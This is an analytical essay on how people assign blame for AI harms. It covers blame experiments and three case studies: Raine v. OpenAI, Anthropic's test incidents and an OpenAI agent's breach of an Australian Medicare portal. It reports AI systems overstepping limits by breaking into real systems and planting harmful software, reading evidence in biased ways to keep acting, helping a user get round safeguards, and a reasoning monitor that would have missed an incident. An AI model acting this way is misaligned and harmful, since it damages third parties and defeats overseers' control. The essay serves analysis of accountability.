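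Readers rated the developer about the same whether or not Brown ordered the hacking. The rating was 78 when he did and 82 when he didn't, a difference that was not significant. Hart and Honoré would have expected Brown's deliberate crime to draw attention away from the developer. The comparison is not quite fair to them, because the developer knew of the danger when Brown ordered the hacking and had only failed to look for it when he didn't. Still, a company that blames a criminal user can't count on people to see the user as the only cause, at least if they know what the company did.

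Readers also distinguished between whether Brown caused the loss and whether it would have happened without him. When Brown was malicious and the story included no developer, they put the chance of the loss without him at about 24 out of 100. When they learned that the developer had released a system it knew could help attack banks, they put that chance at 59. They still rated Brown 86 as the cause, even though they thought the loss would probably have happened anyway.

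Each side therefore has a reason to name different actors when explaining the harm. A lawyer for a user who made an innocent request would benefit from describing the developer's shortcuts and the AI's component parts, while the developer would benefit from presenting the AI as a single thing and saying little about how it reached the market.

### Whether people blame machines more than humans

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether people blame machines or humans more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) used stories in which a human and a computer shared the driving. In one, a driver's brakes fail as a pedestrian appears ahead. The driver could swerve into an empty lane and the software could overrule him, but neither acts. When both made a mistake like this, people blamed the software less than the human. But in 2021 Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and Lagnado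 found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested.

One explanation is that people respond to the broken norm, not to whether a human or a machine broke it. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in three studies that people blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally. Blaming one party more led people to blame the other less. However, people may not always apply the same norms to humans and machines. In a 2015 experiment on moral dilemmas, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

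When nobody knows whether a person or an AI made a mistake, people seem to lean towards blaming the person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to consider two workers at a bank who had mishandled loan applications, without specifying which was at fault. Participants divided responsibility with a slider, and gave a human worker roughly 7 to 14 points more out of 100 when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the worker.

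Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to participants' belief that the human had more autonomy, or freedom to act, than the AI. In their analysis, this belief accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants answered the questions about autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have chosen those answers to justify how they had assigned it.

Autonomy would also explain why Carro and Lagnado's readers blamed the AI so heavily. They had read that it acted on its own initiative, whereas people who read the bank workers' story had only their usual assumptions about software. On this view, people's attitude to machines depends on the case. They blame whoever was free to act otherwise, and blame the human if they can't tell.

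Results can also depend on how researchers ask the question. Joo's 2024 study linked seeing a mind in an AI to blaming it more. In some of the experiments, Joo encouraged participants to see a mind in the AI by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Scimex's summary of the study, *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, reports that blame on the company fell when participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but stayed the same when they rated each party separately.

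Describing an AI in human terms may not, by itself, do much to change whom people hold responsible for harm. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read articles about AI. Some articles described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* likewise found no significant effect from describing an AI medical adviser in human or mechanical terms. However, a ranking of three parties is a crude measure, and neither result rules out a gradual effect from years of reading descriptions of AI in human terms.

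### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argued that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

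One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Later accounts gave more weight to the confusing control room and to managers who had put off repairs to save money.

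Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people judged them as if they had known what the plant was doing. Her crumple zone argument is therefore partly about fairness, and someone who expects more of trained operators could reject it without disputing the facts.

The idea applies to people whose job is to check an AI's work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who gets the blame for not noticing that a medical chatbot has recommended the wrong medicine. It also notes that after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim.

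Carro and Lagnado's shopping trip scenario is a small test of the crumple zone idea. The developer said Brown was supposed to be supervising the AI, and he had left it alone. He looks like an ideal crumple zone, yet readers rated him 38 as a cause and the developer 82. This may differ from Three Mile Island because these readers learned about everyone's failings at once. After a real accident, people often learn of the operator's mistake within days, while an inquiry may take months to uncover the decisions of designers and managers. If so, a nearby human is most at risk of blame early on, when people know little else and, as Nyilasy and colleagues found, tend to assume the human was in charge.

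### Where the machine's share goes

American courts can't hold an AI system at fault, because it is not a legal person. Jurors who blame the AI must therefore give its share of the fault to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives that share. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a business's data. Each participant judged two of four cases, dividing fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it.

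About 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all participants that the AI couldn't bear any fault, and asked them to divide it again. One participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the same participant gave the victim 25, the deployer 30 and the user 45, so the deployer's share fell even though the AI's 15 per cent had to be reassigned.

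How common this is depends on how one thinks the AI's share of blame should be reassigned. If the deployer ought to inherit all of it, as an employer generally answers for an employee, then some of it went elsewhere in 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. But it also seems reasonable for a juror to scale up the other three shares in proportion, and by that standard the victim or the user got too much in 27 per cent of verdicts. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI at the same point, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

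Blaming the machine can therefore cost the victim money. Many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If the damages were $100,000, the juror who raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 per cent would have cut the payment from $90,000 to $75,000.

Victims may also be left dissatisfied if people blame an AI and the law gives them no acceptable way to punish it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) calls this possible outcome a "satisfaction gap". Researchers have hardly begun to study which punishments the public would accept.

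### From blame to support for regulation

Stone's theory implies that people who accept different causes for an AI harm should favour different remedies. Most experiments on blame don't test this. Carro and Lagnado, for example, asked who caused the loss but not what anyone should do about it. Gusfield's distinction between who caused a problem and who should fix it also matters here, because Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

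Pollsters ask people whom they blame for AI harm and which policies they want, but don't connect the two answers. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility, and 56 per cent chose the company that built and deployed the AI. In the same poll, 64 per cent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes and 61 per cent wanted stricter rules on testing, while only 24 per cent favoured self-regulation. At least 8 per cent of respondents must have wanted companies to be liable without thinking the company was most responsible. The published results don't show whether people who blamed the company were more likely to favour regulation.

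*Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026) reports a survey of 705 people in which views of a company's responsibility for an AI harm, such as discrimination, were linked to anger and empathy. Those feelings in turn predicted both forgiveness of the company and demand for AI regulation. But a survey can't establish which of these came first.

A causal story may have little room to change whether people want regulation at all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that even the less popular ways of regulating AI scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a serious risk and among those who knew more about it, but had no clear relation to political ideology. A causal story might still affect which kind of regulation people prefer, such as penalties for users or tests before release.

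Fear of AI can also grow without any change in whom people blame. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people articles that warned of catastrophe. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing, but ranked users and developers much as before. Since people who see more risk also tend to support regulation, a campaign might win support for it by frightening people without persuading them of a new cause. That would be a problem for Stone's account, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask about regulation, so the effect on support is a guess.

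Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence of reasoning in the opposite direction, from remedy to cause. They taught some jurors a rule with a threshold, where a small change in someone's share of fault would greatly change what the victim could collect. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned rules without one. One juror raised the deployer's share from 10 per cent to 51, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share too. The juror explained this by supposing that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe, which the case didn't mention. Such jurors were rare, but they didn't admit that the money had influenced them, and most politicians wouldn't either.

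To test Stone's claim properly, researchers would randomly assign people to read that the same AI harm came from misuse, an untested system or a goal nobody gave the system, then ask them which policies they support. None of these studies did this. Carro and Lagnado have already written most of the stories, so the experiment would need little more than questions about policy.

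## Three AI cases and the causes given for them

Unlike most participants in experiments, people in real disputes have money, votes or a reputation at stake. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 left enough public evidence to compare Stone's theory with what people said and did. One is a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, one concerns AI models that broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and one concerns an AI agent that got into an Australian government website.

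### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, first used OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework. Over several months he began to discuss suicide with it, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and offered to draft a note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). Both sides rely on records of these conversations, so they disagree less about what ChatGPT wrote than about what caused his death.

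The parents' lawyers ruled out an accident from the start. They called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. In another passage, quoted by Courthouse News, they wrote that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged whatever Adam expressed. This is a mechanical cause in Stone's sense, since the designers wanted a product that agrees with people and keeps them talking, and the chatbot worked as they intended. But the parents don't allege that anyone at OpenAI wanted Adam to die. In their account, the company's part in the death is an inadvertent cause of a serious kind, because the company knew about the risk and took it.

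The parents argue that OpenAI could have acted differently because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. As a motive, their lawyers promise to prove that OpenAI rushed the product to market for billions of dollars, according to Arshad (2025) in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. The parents also allege that the company brought the launch forward to beat Google. Others might have blamed a structural cause, competition that pushes every company to hurry. But competition cannot be a defendant, and *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) instead names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors.

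In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its own rules before Adam's death, first by telling the model not to leave a conversation about self-harm and later by taking suicide off its list of forbidden subjects. Their lawyers described the amendment as a move from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. This is the move towards intent that Stone describes, and the lawyers made it after finding evidence for it. But *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* still begins with defective design, failure to warn and negligence, none of which requires proof of intent. The stronger accusation matters mainly for punitive damages, which a California jury can award if a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety, even if it didn't intend to hurt anyone.

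OpenAI has given two accounts. On the day the parents sued, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and conceded that they could become less reliable in long conversations. That account describes an accident in the AI sense and an inadvertent cause in Stone's. In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that, to the extent that anything had, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. It added that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

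The second account blames the victim and an illness that began before the company was involved, as Stone would expect of a defendant. A company has reason to sound concerned and ready to improve in public, and to deny liability in court. OpenAI's legal answer is weaker evidence of what it believes, because defence lawyers usually list every defence they might want to avoid losing the right to use it later. Legal experts also told the Daily Journal that the case could depend on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. If it does, OpenAI could win without persuading anyone of its account of the cause.

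The word "unforeseeable" is the weakest part of the answer. OpenAI had forbidden people to use ChatGPT for self-harm, so it had almost certainly considered that they might. A month before filing the answer, it had also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, the kind of figure Stone's argument from calculated risk requires.

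The misuse story has another difficulty. Adam did get round some of the safeguards, as The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death* notes, but The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had suggested the pretext he used. If so, the product helped him break the rule that OpenAI accuses him of breaking. The simplest version of the parents' story, in which ChatGPT only encouraged him, is also wrong if OpenAI's count is correct, because ChatGPT suggested more than 100 times that he seek help.

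The parents wanted damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, two months before it denied having caused the death. Both sides could favour these controls while disagreeing about the cause. If ChatGPT is dangerous to children, parents need a way to limit it, and if the problem is that children use it without permission, parents need a way to find out.

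The encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI* described the lawsuit as ongoing in March 2026. Many others have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, brought three of that month's cases, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old. It accuses OpenAI of negligence in all three, so the cases do not depend entirely on proving intent.

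### Anthropic's test incidents

In the Raine case, opposing parties gave different causes. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave two different causes, within about six weeks of each other, for the same events.

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems, partly to learn how dangerous they are. In the exercises at issue, a model had to find secret information on a fictional target's machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside company. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

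In its July report, Anthropic treated the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. On this account, Claude attacked real targets because it took them for part of the exercise. That makes the cause inadvertent for Anthropic and its partner, who should have checked the connection, while the model acted on false information it had been given. In August the company still spoke of a "failure of operational security", though it also conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned", as TechSpot reported.

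The September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic now thought its models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

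It changed its mind because of experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, altered the evidence it saw and watched what it did. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had put harmful software in a public repository, and fifteen systems had installed it. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. If that belief had explained its actions, stronger evidence that the surroundings were real should have stopped it. But the model mostly carried on, even though it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

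The other two models gave different results. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company shared its name with the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it found out otherwise, but when the researchers reran that moment, it usually continued. The July explanation therefore fails for Opus 4.7, which never mistook its target for a fake one, and is doubtful for Mythos 5. It fits the research model best, although even that model had read the evidence in a biased way.

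A separate incident also counts against blaming the configuration alone. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a wrong setting can't explain what happened.

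Still, the misconfiguration was a real cause. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The misconfiguration and the models' conduct were both necessary, so which one to emphasize depends on what the explanation is for. The misconfiguration matters more to someone trying to make next week's tests safe, who can disconnect the network, while the model's conduct matters more to someone deciding whether to give Claude access to a company's computers.

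Outsiders also gave causes that suited their work. Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, had called an earlier break-in by an OpenAI model more of a containment story than an attacker story. His *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents, that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. The lesson suits a company that sells security, which doesn't make it wrong. One analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* observed that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would have hacked anybody without prompting. This moves the cause back towards the people who set the task, but it explains too little, since those people had told the models to attack a fictional target.

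The September account looks like a statement against interest, since customers may forgive a wrong setting more easily than a model that disregards signs of harm. Anthropic could have kept to its earlier story, but it had some reasons to change it. It had agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff, and METR might have contradicted a milder account. Anthropic also wants AI companies to slow down together, partly because, it says, models are hard to test reliably. Misalignment is a much better argument for that policy than a badly configured network. Anthropic was also careful to limit the admission, saying that it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, and that it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

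The remedies followed the diagnosis more closely here than in the other two cases. For the misconfiguration, Anthropic hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. For misalignment, it added tests of the behaviours it had found and expanded its alignment training. It also checked whether the remedies would have worked. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. One set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the original incident because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

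### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, whose developers had asked it to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government body. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been taken (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

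Much of the argument has been about what happened after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

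Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an official release in which Albanese's government described the culprit as "a rogue AI agent". "Rogue" could mean a machine out of control or one with purposes of its own, so it doesn't settle which of Stone's categories applies. Albanese was clearer about the company, which he said had taken "way too long" to report the breach.

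OpenAI apologised. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to, and calls this "a new kind of cyber incident". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the models had not been following directions. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said that the agent had done something unintended "in an accidental way". But OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about incidents of "misalignment", which sounds much more alarming than "accidental".

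The word may also matter in law. Under Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing, that charge would be hard to prove. Several Australian experts wanted a prosecution anyway. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, proposed changing the law to address this difficulty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him as saying there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a loaded gun presents the company as reckless.

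Others looked at the government's own role. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asked who was responsible for keeping the government's systems secure. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, wrote that the breach had exposed gaps in the country's defences. Defence minister Richard Marles replied that Australia's protections were really good and its agencies among the best in the world.

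Marles was citing the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The review calls OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also finds fault with the government, whose procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for incidents like this one, and whose agencies needed to share information better. It also names a structural cause, the market's rewards for building more capable systems quickly. Like Lord Cullen's institutional explanation of Piper Alpha, this one comes with a remedy that somebody has the power to carry out, because governments can create equally strong incentives for safety.

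| Speaker | Cause given | Place in Stone's table | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanese | A rogue agent and a company slow to report it | Unclear for the agent, inadvertent for the company | Regulator, penalties, rapid notification |
| OpenAI | An agent that acted without direction, in a new kind of incident | Inadvertent, but worded as accidental | Its own safeguards, faster warnings, help with Australia's defences |
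| Burke | A company that should have known the danger | Inadvertent, close to intentional | New criminal offence |
| Pearlman | Gaps in Australia's defences | Inadvertent, for the government | Better defences and AI safeguards |
| Official review | Pressure to build quickly, and procedures made for other threats | Complex, plus inadvertence by the company and the government | Mandatory reporting, stronger incentives, better coordination |

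OpenAI's remedies matched its account of the cause. It promised earlier warnings and offered money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This may be good advice, but it makes the victim's weak defences part of the cause.

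OpenAI's claim that the incident was new is a poor excuse for the delay. According to Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, the company had reported on 21 July that another of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had therefore already dealt with a similar incident in public when its staff recorded the Medicare breach in August. Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and accepted that this had been a mistake.

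On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could punish companies that ignore safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also agreed to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to avoid. This offence would make inadvertence punishable, so prosecutors would not have to present it as intent. The legislation is due in 2027.

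Much of this programme predates the explanation given for it. In July, before anyone in the government knew of the breach, Albanese called in a speech for Australia to set terms for AI companies before they built whatever they wanted, Inside Story reports. The Greens senator David Shoebridge responded to the government's plan with a call for an independent regulator, according to The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. Officials had also considered a power to make other organisations disclose data breaches quickly, though iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* links that proposal to criminals who impersonate the agency. The official review calls the breach a "galvanising opportunity", which is close to what Kingdon meant by a policy window.

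The breach did change the government's plans, however. *Keep Australians safe*, an earlier policy statement from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out a plan to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new institute to test AI systems and advise the regulators. By November the government wanted a regulator solely for AI. The day after the breach became public, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described mandatory reporting as a possibility. This remedy follows most directly from the case, though it addresses the delay and would not have kept the agent out.

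### What the cases have in common

Most speakers gave a cause that suited their interests. The Raines blamed the company they were suing, OpenAI blamed a user in court, a security firm blamed weak containment, and Australian ministers blamed a foreign company more than their own agencies. The admissions speakers made against their own interests are more informative. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards weakened in long conversations and that it had told Australia too late. Anthropic withdrew an explanation that was more favourable to its product, and Albanese's own department criticised the government's procedures.

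These admissions count against a crude version of Stone's theory, in which people always deny whatever they can. They don't refute a subtler version, in which people give explanations that serve their interests, because a researcher can nearly always find such an interest afterwards. An apology protects a company's reputation, for example, and a department that finds fault with its procedures may get more staff. To test the theory fairly, a researcher would have to write down each party's interests before hearing its explanation. The best evidence in these cases comes from OpenAI's two accounts of Adam Raine's death, because the company and the conversations stayed the same while the audience changed.

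Both AI companies said that their models had done things nobody told them to do, and both accepted that preventing this was their job. Neither tried to escape responsibility by arguing that its system had acted on its own, although critics of the idea of a purposeful machine had feared that companies would. They may have had little choice, because since January 2026 California law has barred anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Australian proposal for a "failure to prevent" offence would rule out a similar argument in criminal cases.

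Remedies often came before the causes people later gave for them. California's law on companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Supporters pointed to Adam Raine's death, but a state senator had introduced the bill that January, when Adam was still alive. The earlier death of a Florida boy who had used a different company's chatbot had already given supporters a reason for the bill. In both California and Australia, a new case gave supporters a further reason for a remedy they already wanted. A second, similar death is evidence that the first diagnosis was right, which makes their use of the new case less suspicious.

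In each case, the facts ruled out some causal stories. OpenAI's terms made it hard to call suicidal use of ChatGPT unforeseeable, and Anthropic's reruns undermined the claim that its models had simply been fooled. In Australia, the agent was doing ordinary research, so nobody could blame a malicious user. But most of this evidence came from the developers. Anthropic searched its own transcripts, about 481 million of them by September. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. The government's nine-day delay, by contrast, became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. No outsider could have made a similar request of OpenAI in July, when there was no public sign that anything had happened.
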